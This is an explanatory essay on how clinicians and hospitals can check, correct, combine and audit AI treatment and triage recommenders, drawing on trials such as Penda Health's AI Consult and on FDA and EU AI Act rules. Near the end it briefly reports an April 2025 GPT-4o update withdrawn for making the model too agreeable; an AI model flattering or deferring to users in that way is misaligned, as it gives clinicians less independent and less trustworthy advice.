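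Checking the chart takes longer, and few clinicians could do it for every recommendation. Suppose a full check takes three minutes and catches half of all errors. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, clinicians need 20 checks, or an hour, on average to catch one error. If they check only a flagged group in which 40% are wrong, they need five checks, or 15 minutes. It therefore makes sense for clinicians to write down their own decision and compare it with the recommendation every time, but to reserve the full check for disagreements, flagged cases, and decisions where a mistake would be serious.

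A trial of warnings suggests that directing attention in this way can work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating based on the ratings of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't separate the effect of showing the benchmark accuracy from that of the traffic light. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models probably detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves.

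Expertise in the task matters more than familiarity with AI. In the mammogram study, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones, though they still misread most of those mammograms. In the antidepressant study, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were more confident in the treatments they chose but slightly less accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity.

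The clinicians who gain most from a recommender are often the least able to check it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when output is harder to verify. Even senior surgeons are non-specialists when they ask OpenEvidence about non-surgical topics.

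A non-specialist can still do much of the checking, because confirming a dose, a date or a recent treatment requires access to the chart but not specialist knowledge. Judging whether a tumor is operable or whether a patient could tolerate a drug does require that knowledge. A clinician who could not have made that judgment without the recommender should ask a specialist, even if every fact in the recommendation is correct.

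## Acting when the recommendation may be wrong in either direction

A clinician who still doubts a recommendation after checking it might adjust it, for example by giving slightly less of a drug than the program proposes. This works if the program usually proposes too much. If it sometimes proposes too much and sometimes too little, giving less corrects some doses and makes the errors in others larger.

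### Why a habitual correction fails

Suppose a program's recommended dose is too high by d with probability p and too low by d otherwise. A clinician who follows it is always off by d, so the mean squared error is d². A clinician who always lowers the dose by d gives the right dose with probability p. In the other cases the dose was already too low by d and is now too low by 2d, a squared error of 4d². The mean squared error is therefore

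4(1 − p)d²

This is smaller than d² only if p is greater than 3/4. Even if two out of three wrong doses are too high, the habit does worse than leaving the dose alone.

A smaller adjustment is less risky. If the clinician lowers every dose by s, the mean squared error is

p(d − s)² + (1 − p)(d + s)² = d² − 2(2p − 1)ds + s²

Suppose a recommended dose is too low by d with probability p and too high by d otherwise, and a clinician adds the same amount s to every recommendation. The mean squared error in the dose is smallest when s = (2p − 1)d. At p = 1/2 the best shift is zero, so habitually raising or lowering the dose increases that error.

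| Share of errors that are too high (p) | Best shift | Error with the best shift | Error after lowering by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00d² | 2.00d² |
| 60% | 0.2d | 0.96d² | 1.60d² |
| 75% | 0.5d | 0.75d² | 1.00d² |
| 90% | 0.8d | 0.36d² | 0.40d² |

Squared error counts an error of 2d as four times as bad as an error of d, which suits drugs whose harm rises steeply as the dose moves away from the right one. If harm rises only in proportion to the error, lowering the dose by d helps whenever p exceeds 1/2. At p = 1/2, lowering the dose has no benefit by either measure.

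The calculation also assumes that every recommendation is wrong, but a usable program is often right, and lowering every dose makes its right doses too low. If the program is right for at least half of patients and its errors are all of size d, lowering every dose by d can't reduce the mean squared error, even if all the errors are too high, because it makes at least as many doses wrong as it corrects.

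In triage, a blanket correction can do harm even when the direction of error is well known. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, used 112 written cases and four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24–48 hours, and immediate assessment. Of the chatbots' 786 wrong recommendations, 763 (97%) were too urgent. The published totals imply that moving every recommendation down one level would raise overall accuracy from 53% to about 55%. But no patient would then be recommended immediate assessment, which the chatbots had correctly recommended in 392 of 415 emergency trials.

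Weilnhammer and colleagues corrected the levels more selectively, with a separate relabeling rule for each chatbot. A rule might leave "immediate" unchanged and change only the levels below it. Accuracy rose, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. However, the test used reworded messages about the same 112 cases, so it doesn't show that the rules would work for new patients.

### Errors with no direction

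When a program recommends a drug rather than a dose, a clinician can't adjust the recommendation up or down. Suppose a program chooses among four antibiotics and is right 70% of the time, and each of the other three is the right choice in 10% of cases. A clinician who switches to another drug only because they distrust the program will be right 10% of the time. Doubt about the recommendation is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show which drug to use instead.

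A hospital could learn a replacement rule by recording which drug the reviewers preferred each time they rejected the program's choice. If they nearly always replaced drug A with drug B for one type of infection, clinicians who doubted a recommendation of drug A for that infection would know to consider drug B. Learning these rules takes many cases, because four drugs allow twelve substitutions.

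A plan with several parts can recommend too much of one treatment and too little of another. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, a review, notes that language models may recommend radiotherapy too often in breast cancer. It adds that they may also differ from experts on chemotherapy and genetic counseling, which could mean recommending too much, too little or something else. It therefore makes sense to score each part of a plan separately. Some plans don't fit on a scale of intensity. For example, Gemini proposed palliative chemotherapy for patients whom the colorectal board wanted to operate on, which meant more drug treatment but less chance of a cure.

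### Responses that work for errors in either direction

A clinician who can't tell which way a recommendation errs still has several options.

| Response | When it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Get the missing information | The result could change the decision and will arrive in time | Delay, and any risk from the test |
| Ask a specialist | The specialist judges independently and is good at this type of case | A second expert's time |
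| Take a reversible or staged step | The other option stays open, and someone will review the patient | Follow-up, and incomplete treatment in the meantime |
| Combine independent judgments | The errors overlap little | A second full judgment in every case |

Language models' answers often specify the missing information that the advice depends on. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had six models answer 60 triage cases in free text. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the answers made urgent care conditional on information the model didn't have, such as whether the patient's blood glucose was above a certain level. A clinician who gets such an answer should find out the missing information before deciding whether to accept the advice.

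More information is useful only if it bears on the decision. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases, with 16 variants of each. Half of the cases included test results and other measurements. For patients who could safely stay at home, these cut the share of answers that were too urgent from 95.3% to 34.4%. But they did not help a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool always sent him to the emergency department when it had no results, but when it had them, it recommended an evaluation within 24–48 hours in 5 of 16 answers, and in one it called his potassium and creatinine reassuring. For another man, who had thought about taking an overdose, the tool displayed a crisis message in all 16 variants without test results and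 in none of the 16 with normal ones, although normal blood tests give no information about the risk of suicide.

**A specialist.** *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure described earlier, in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. In simulations using ten existing datasets of two-option decisions, four of them medical, the procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

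The gain came from disagreements in which the AI was right. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these, while people who saw its advice switched to its answer in only 34%. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who saw its advice. These disagreements probably involved cases that were harder for everyone.

Compared with people working alone, the procedure raised accuracy by 15.9 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 17.2 points where the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the same gains and losses applied to a case type in which a recommender was right only 40% of the time, the procedure would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The choice of specialist also matters, because the procedure did worse than ordinary AI advice with a weak second person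 and 6 to 17 points better with a strong one.

A clinician can take a reversible or staged step, such as keeping a patient overnight for observation instead of choosing between discharge and a long admission. The next morning's examination shows which of the two the patient needs. This works only if a wrong first step becomes apparent before it does lasting harm, and if a named person is responsible for the review. Starting a drug at a low dose is also a staged step, but it errs towards undertreatment until someone raises the dose, so it doesn't suit a patient who may need the full dose today.

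**Combined judgments.** When a recommendation is a number, the clinician can average it with an independent judgment. If both judgments are unbiased and have the same variance, and their errors have correlation ρ, the average has

(1 + ρ)/2

of the variance of either one. Independent errors (ρ = 0) leave half the variance, a correlation of 0.6 leaves 80%, and a correlation of 1 leaves all of it. In the dose example with p = 1/2, two independent judgments err in opposite directions half the time and cancel exactly. The rest of the time their average is off by d, so the mean squared error falls from d² to d²/2, and nobody has to know which judgment was too high.

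Averaging two judgments doesn't remove a bias they share. If both tend to be 10 mg too high, their average will too. The average can also be worse than the better judgment alone. If their errors are independent, this happens when the other judgment has more than three times the variance of the better one. Some averages also make no sense. If one judgment is to give a full course of chemotherapy and the other is to give none, half a course may be worse than either.

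Judgments that can't be averaged can be combined by voting or by rank. Zöller and colleagues used ranks to combine diagnoses, where errors usually have no direction. Physicians and language models each listed up to five diagnoses in order. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers weighted these points by how accurate physicians, or that particular model, had been on other cases. One physician combined with one model did better than either alone.

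The combination worked because physicians and models often listed diagnoses that the other had missed. When a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician's list included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. A combined list from five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time. Wrong answers also seldom gathered enough points to win, since there were more than 83,000 disorders to choose from. A recommender that chooses among five treatments will share wrong answers with clinicians more often, so combining their answers probably helps less. The study also used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and didn't consider what treatment would follow from each diagnosis.

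Shared errors reduce the benefit of voting, just as they reduce the benefit of averaging. In the cancer diagnosis experiment *Tool and Trainer?*, voting helped more among people who had AI assistance during the task, because their remaining errors were more varied.

### Working through one decision

Suppose a clinician must decide whether to treat a patient, and the recommendation could be wrong in either direction. Treating a patient who doesn't need it carries a loss of 6, and withholding treatment from a patient who does need it carries a loss of 10. A short test before deciding always gives the right answer and carries a loss of 2, whether or not the patient needs treatment. These losses are only illustrative, and they combine harm, discomfort and expense in one unit.

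| Action | Loss if treatment was needed | Loss if it was not | Expected loss at 10% chance of need | At 30% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat now | 0 | 6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Withhold | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Test, then decide | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The test has the smallest worst-case loss, at 2, compared with 6 for treating and 10 for withholding. If q is the probability that the patient needs treatment, the expected loss is 6(1 − q) for treating, 10q for withholding and 2 for testing. Testing therefore has a smaller expected loss than withholding when q is above 0.20, and a smaller one than treating when q is below about 0.67. To choose the test, the clinician needs only some confidence that q lies between these values, not a precise estimate.

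An imperfect test is less attractive. If it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether or not the patient needs treatment, and the clinician always acts on it, the range narrows to between 0.27 and 0.53. The worst loss is then 12, because the patient might get a false negative after taking the test and go without necessary treatment. A clinician who most wants to avoid the worst outcome should therefore treat at once.

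Delay can rule out testing first. Suppose waiting for the test adds a further loss if the patient needed treatment. Testing has its greatest advantage at q = 0.375, where treating and withholding both have an expected loss of 3.75. If the added loss exceeds about 4.7, testing first is worse even there, so it is never the best choice. This threshold is well below the loss from withholding treatment entirely from a patient who needs it.

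The main part of Ramaswamy and colleagues' test included two emergencies, diabetic ketoacidosis and a worsening asthma attack, and 33 of the tool's 64 answers to them recommended an evaluation within 24–48 hours. In an extra test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, all 128 answers were urgent enough. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool does badly when the urgency depends on how the illness will develop. A clinician should therefore consider how fast the patient could get worse before deciding to wait for a test result. A patient who could get worse within hours should go where staff can test and treat at the same time.

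### Recording the direction of errors

A hospital can learn which way its recommender system tends to err by recording a signed error for each adjudicated case. Weilnhammer and colleagues number the levels of urgency from 1 to 4 and subtract the right level from the recommended one, so a positive result means the recommendation was too urgent. The chatbots they tested averaged +0.47 levels.

The average error alone isn't enough, because six recommendations one level too high and six one level too low have an average error of zero, just as twelve right ones do. For each case type, the record should show how many recommendations were right, too intensive, not intensive enough, or wrong in some other way. It should also include the program's original recommendations, because a record of what clinicians finally did would mix the program's errors with the clinicians' corrections.

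A small number of errors is weak evidence of whether a recommender tends to err too high or too low. The German study of treatment after surgery had six errors in each direction, so the exact 95% interval for the share that are too high runs from about 21% to 79%. (Wilson's method, used earlier, gives 25% to 75%.) Even if all twelve errors were too high, the interval would begin at 74%, just below the three quarters needed for a full correction. With 36 of 40 errors too high, it would begin at 76%. A recommender that is right 90% of the time makes 40 errors in about 400 cases, and those cases would all have to be of one type.

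Few hospitals will have that many, but a smaller record can still guide what the clinician checks. If most known errors in frail patients were recommendations for overly intensive treatment, the clinician can first ask whether this patient could tolerate the treatment. If the pattern later turns out to be due to chance, asking will have taken a few minutes, whereas automatically reducing the treatment might have left patients undertreated.

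The least harmful recommender may make more errors in one direction than the other. With the losses above and no test available, treating is the better choice whenever the chance of need exceeds 37.5%. A recommender that follows this rule will treat patients with a 40% chance of need, and six in ten of them won't need it. It would overtreat more often than it undertreated, but making it more cautious about treating would increase the total harm. The psychiatric chatbots showed a similar trade-off, since those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more.

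### Studies in which the direction depends on the case

In *Stage II colon cancer*, Birsin, Jeral and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT-5 with a tumor board on 179 patients who had undergone surgery. The options were observation, chemotherapy with a single type of drug, and a stronger combination that includes oxaliplatin. The 91.1% agreement mentioned earlier counts the two kinds of chemotherapy as one. Agreement was 70.4% when all three options were kept separate. About 37 of the 53 disagreements were therefore over which chemotherapy to give, and only about 16 were over whether to give any.

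When the model disagreed with the board, it mostly recommended more intensive treatment. Agreement was lower for patients aged 70 or over, those too unwell to work, and those with several risk factors. This would fit a tendency to overtreat older and frailer patients, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the model recommended more or less treatment than the board did for these groups. A clinician treating an older or frailer patient has good reason to question a recommendation for oxaliplatin, but not to remove it by habit, because the stronger treatment may be right if the patient has several risk factors.

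Triage tests show the direction of error for each kind of case more clearly. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, and the table includes the best and worst performers.

| Test | Cases | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Could stay at home | 83 of 128 (65%) | Not possible |
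| ChatGPT Health | Emergencies | Not possible | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric | Needed assessment within a week | 80% | None |
| 15 chatbots, psychiatric | Emergencies | Not possible | 23 of 415 (6%) |
| ChatGPT-5.5, respiratory | All | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7 of 150 (5%) |
| Grok 4.1, respiratory | All | 11 of 150 (7%) | 20 of 150 (13%) |

ChatGPT-5.5's respiratory errors are almost evenly split between too much and too little urgency, so shifting all its advice in one direction would not improve it. But 4 of its 7 insufficiently urgent answers were among the 50 high-risk cases. For all three chatbots, such answers were about two and a half times as common in high-risk cases as in other cases. A clinician therefore has more reason to suspect too little urgency when the patient is at high risk.

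When the correct answer is at one end of a scale, a system can err in only one direction, so the balance of its errors depends on which cases it was tested on. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, 25 of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so for half the cases the six models could not overestimate the urgency. The same models would show a different balance of errors in a clinic that sees few emergencies.

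The answer format can also change the direction in which models appear to err. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave their six models the standard version of Ramaswamy and colleagues' four emergency cases. When the models had to choose a letter, as in the original test, 17% of answers were not urgent enough. When the cases were written as patient-style messages, the figure was 50% for answers in free text and 21% for answers by letter. Many of the free-text answers advised the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned, but the scoring recorded this advice only as "within 24–48 hours".

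Two language models scored each written answer across all 60 cases. When the cases included measurements, 76 judgments were that the answer was too urgent and 34 that it was not urgent enough. With symptoms only, the counts were 94 and 103. A clinician who enters a case without vital signs may therefore get advice that errs in a different direction from advice on the same patient with them.

The two groups also disagree about what the right answer was. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in these emergencies. But asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 insufficiently urgent answers, and the physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the asthma had to be an emergency. The 52% therefore partly reflects a dispute about asthma. The five answers that told a man with laboratory evidence of ketoacidosis to wait are harder to defend.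 Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show how it would answer in its own words.

### When a correction outlives its version

A correction learned on one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models the same 45 cases ten times each and had them choose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. Whenever GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong, it chose care that was too urgent. The same was true of 69% of o4-mini-high's errors and 99% of those made by GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Someone who learned from the oldest model to expect only overly urgent advice would have been wrong about nearly a third of o4-mini-high's errors.

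Kopka and colleagues also tested a correction that takes the least urgent of the ten answers. It raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, though the effect ranged from a 12-point gain to a slight loss, depending on the model. Taking the most urgent answer lowered accuracy by 6 points on average.

The least-urgent rule was harmless in emergencies for every model except GPT-5, because the others recommended emergency care in every run of both emergency cases. GPT-5 missed one of the two cases in 2 of 10 runs without reasoning and in 3 of 10 with it, so the rule would have sent that patient to less urgent care. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 missed neither case. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a hospital that had adopted the rule with an earlier model would have had no warning in its own records before switching to GPT-5.

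The damage can be much larger than the original benefit. Suppose 90% of a program's recommended doses are too high by d and the rest are too low by d. Clinicians learn to lower every dose by d, which cuts the mean squared error from d² to 0.4d². After an update, only 40% of the doses are too high. The same habit now gives a mean squared error of 2.4d², although following the program would still give d². If the update instead removes the errors completely, the habit makes every dose too low by d.

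A newer version of a model isn't reliably better. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer models in four families. Gemini Pro's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but the share of emergencies it recognized fell by 3.6 points. Claude Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.4 points, while its recognition of emergencies rose by 7.1. A hospital that changes suppliers faces the same problem. In liver and bile duct cancer, Palzer and colleagues found that Claude asked for further tests much more often than GPT-5.4 did, so a habit of skipping the tests Claude suggests would be a poor one to keep after switching to GPT-5.4.

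Each entry in the signed record should therefore include the model version and settings. Any correction should apply only to the version on which the hospital measured it, and should lapse when the audit detects a change. Until the hospital has adjudicated enough cases with the new version, the old record can serve as a weak prior, equivalent to perhaps a few cases, and clinicians can go back to the responses that don't depend on the direction of the error.

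## Auditing the system after it enters use

A hospital has to keep checking its recommender's accuracy, because earlier estimates go out of date as its patients, treatments and software change. The most detailed public example of such checking comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays the model's advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship but are not physicians.

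### Testing on local cases

Before anyone relies on a recommender, the hospital should run it on past cases and then on new ones with the output hidden. Some errors appear only locally. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 Penda records from July to September 2024. The model had read "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It had also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi lies at about 1,800 meters, where blood oxygen is normally lower.

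Penda built a hidden mode into the second version of AI Consult, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. It runs automatically and rates each part of a visit green (no concern), yellow (moderate concern) or red (a safety problem that the clinician must acknowledge). In early 2025, half of the clinicians saw these ratings; for the rest, the tool ran hidden. Penda had tested it extensively, but found only in real use that many simultaneous requests slowed it so much that advice came too late. A hidden trial should therefore include the load of an ordinary working day.

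### What to log

For each case, the hospital should log the system's input and recommendation, the software version and settings, and the clinician's provisional and final decisions. For *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) recorded health workers' care plans in two Nigerian clinics before and after feedback from a language model. Physicians who had seen the same patients then assessed both plans without knowing which was which.

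Unless the clinician's provisional decision is recorded, an auditor can't tell whether the advice caused an error or endorsed one. In the review of Penda's records, the panel found harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and the final notes reflected it at least partly in 67 (58%). Clinicians acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice. But they also report that most of the advice rated as a major safety concern involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing is counted as following such advice, so the 58% includes some of the clinicians' own errors.

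### Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements

The hospital then draws a sample of logged cases for blinded review. Reviewing only disagreements saves time but misses every error that the clinician and the recommender share. Suppose they agree in 800 of 1,000 cases and are both wrong in 5% of those, or 40 cases. If the recommender is also wrong in 60 of the 200 disagreements, the hospital would count only 60 of its 100 errors and put its error rate at 6% instead of 10%.

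A random sample of 100 agreements would contain about five of the shared errors. The 95% interval would run from 2% to 11%, or about 17 to 89 errors among the 800 agreements. This range is wide, but much better than assuming there are no shared errors.

A review of visits at Penda suggests that auditing only red alerts would miss many errors. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had seen AI Consult's ratings found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the final treatment rating was red and 33.6% of those where it was green. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common in green visits as in red ones (30.7% and 29.4%). The reviewers often disagreed with one another (kappa was 0.22 for treatment errors), so these rates are uncertain.

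### How many cases are enough

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A hospital that finds no errors in 30 cases therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 10%.

| Cases reviewed, with no errors | Error rate the hospital can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
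| 60 | 5% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases soon after the first version of AI Consult went live. It could assess 99 of them and found no unsafe advice, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%. The later panel found unsafe advice in 7.8% of cases. At that rate, the audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

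The two groups probably counted different things. If only the panel's major safety concerns count, the rate is 2.5%, and a review of 99 cases would find none about 8% of the time. Penda's team was also judging its own company's tool, and one panel member raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. A hospital should therefore define a harmful recommendation in writing before the review and have two people rate some of the same cases.

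Measuring error rates for rare case types requires a different sampling method. The panel's sample matched the ages of Penda's patients, so only 14 of the 1,469 were 60 or older. None of the 14 received harmful advice, and the published interval is 0% to 0%, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 20%. A hospital can instead review every case of a rare type and only a fraction of the common ones. It must then weight the results by how often each type occurs to get the overall error rate.

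A hospital that sees three such patients a month will need ten months to collect 30 cases, but ten similar hospitals could together collect them in one month. They can pool their cases only if they use the same software version and define the case type and an error in the same way. Each hospital's results should also be reported separately, because the recommender may fail at one hospital for local reasons. Even within Penda, Korom and colleagues found that error rates varied notably between clinics.

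### Waiting for outcomes

Blinded reviewers can judge a decision within days, but its effect on the patient may take much longer to appear. Penda called patients eight days after their visits during the 2025 rollout, but had outcomes for fewer than 40% of them. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians saw AI Consult's ratings were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

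*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the randomized trial that followed, whose results NIHR Birmingham BRC summarized. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and lost only about 1% to follow-up. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favor of AI Consult, but the interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect. Experts more often rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group as appropriate.

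Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare. A hospital that logs 50 cases a day would take over five years to reach that number, and it would probably have replaced the software by then. The hospital should keep its log to add late outcomes, but it can't wait for those outcomes before acting on errors that reviewers find.

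### Setting limits for each case type

The hospital should report the number of cases, the error rate and its interval for each case type, and decide in advance which results will lead it to restrict the recommender. Suppose it will accept an error rate of 5% for a case type but not 15%. The table shows how often two possible rules would restrict the recommender.

| Restrict if reviewers find | Chance of restriction if the true error rate is 5% | If it is 15% |
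|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors in 30 cases | 6% | 68% |
| 6 or more errors in 60 cases | 8% | 90% |

With 30 cases, the hospital would miss an unacceptable error rate about a third of the time. Reviewing more cases helps, but the chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of case types audited. If the hospital applied the first rule to ten types, all with an error rate of 5%, it would have a 47% chance of restricting at least one.

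The hospital should therefore begin by restricting the recommender one step for that case type, for example from acting on its recommendations by default to using it as a second reader. If further cases confirm the problem, the hospital can switch the recommender off for that type. But even one potentially fatal error should lead the hospital to suspend it for similar cases until someone has investigated. An independent safety board had a comparable role in the Penda trial. It reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial, and investigators had to report serious adverse events to it within 48 hours.

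### What override rates can show

The override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians reject, is easy to calculate from the log, and a sudden change is worth investigating. But if a recommender is wrong in 20% of cases and clinicians override it in 20%, they may be rejecting every wrong recommendation or only correct ones.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one rating still red. At first this was 35–40% whether or not clinicians saw the ratings, so displaying the alerts had changed very little. Korom and colleagues note that clinicians may not have seen the alerts, may not have read them, or may have decided against them. Only the last is an override. After Penda made the tool faster and coached its clinicians, the share fell to 20% for those who saw the ratings and stayed at 40% for the others.

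Penda also told clinicians how their own rates compared with their colleagues'. This may have encouraged them to take good advice, but a clinician can also improve their ranking by accepting a bad alert. In the later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 42 of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

The trial also shows that how often clinicians follow advice is a poor measure of the quality of their decisions. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate, and clinicians followed it fully or partly in 76.8% of cases. Yet the panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice in only 232 cases, so they had followed it at least partly in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps clinicians often left out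 important parts of the advice.

### How the system changes its own agreement figures

Once clinicians see a recommendation, their decisions are no longer an independent standard for judging it. Suppose they agree with the recommender in 80% of cases when its output is hidden. If they then see the output and switch to its answer in half of the remaining cases, agreement rises to 90%, although the recommender is no better than before. Cases in which they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one count as agreements, so an audit of disagreements would miss them all.

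Comparing the recommendation with the provisional decision avoids this immediate effect, but over time clinicians may change their provisional decisions too. Among Penda clinicians who saw the ratings, the share of visits in which a first rating was red fell from 45% to 35% during the rollout, while it stayed at 45–50% for the others. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. This is plausible because the blinded physicians also found fewer errors in this group, but the clinicians could also have learned to write notes that avoided red ratings.

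The hospital can separate the system's accuracy from its influence on clinicians by continuing to hide the output in a small random share of cases where this is safe, then comparing agreement in those cases with agreement in the rest. Even when the output is hidden, clinicians may apply what they learned from earlier recommendations, so blinded review remains necessary.

### Starting again with a new version

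Three hundred cases without an error are good evidence about the version of the system that handled them but only weak evidence about the next version, so the count for each case type should restart when the model changes. It should also restart when the instructions or alert thresholds change. Penda adjusted both during the first month of its rollout.

The hospital can save some work by running the new version on stored cases that reviewers have already judged. If it makes the same recommendation as the old version in 270 of 300 cases, the earlier judgments still apply to those, and reviewers need to examine only the other 30. Since a language model's output varies between runs, the hospital should run each case several times. It should then collect new cases, because the stored ones may not include the situations in which the new version fails.

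Auditing a system requires knowing which version was in use. IBM doesn't appear to have published a version history for Watson for Oncology, so readers of the concordance studies from 2017 to 2019 can't tell which studies tested the same version. Part of the difference in concordance between hospitals could have come from changes to Watson.

Hosted language models have the same problem. According to its report, the Penda trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The rollout study ended in April, so it must have used an earlier release, although Agweyu and colleagues call the two tools almost identical. The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April, so either the model changed during the trial or the release date is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI also withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days of releasing it, because it had made the model too agreeable. A clinician who asked ChatGPT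 for a second opinion while the update was live may have got a less independent one, even though the model's name had not changed.

### What the rules require

In the United States, the law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions. The software must not process medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must offer recommendations to support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

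The fourth condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so a program can meet it even if nobody ever reads the explanation. Software for time-critical decisions, such as the sepsis alarms mentioned earlier, may fail this condition, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. Software that meets all four conditions is not subject to the FDA's device requirements, and the guidance contains no instructions for hospitals on how to audit it.

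The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is more demanding on paper. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign trained people to oversee it and to monitor how it works. An organization that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider.

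These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments postponing them are in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, but Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among the regulated products, so most treatment recommenders that count as high-risk will probably fall under the later date.

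The table compares the hospital's audit with these two texts. EU medical device law separately requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

| Audit step | FDA guidance | EU AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the hospital's own cases before use | Not required | Not required of the hospital |
| Log the system's operation | Not required | Required, and the hospital must keep automatic logs for at least six months |
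| Log the clinician's provisional and final decisions | Not required | Not required |
| Review a blinded sample that includes agreements | Not required | Not required |
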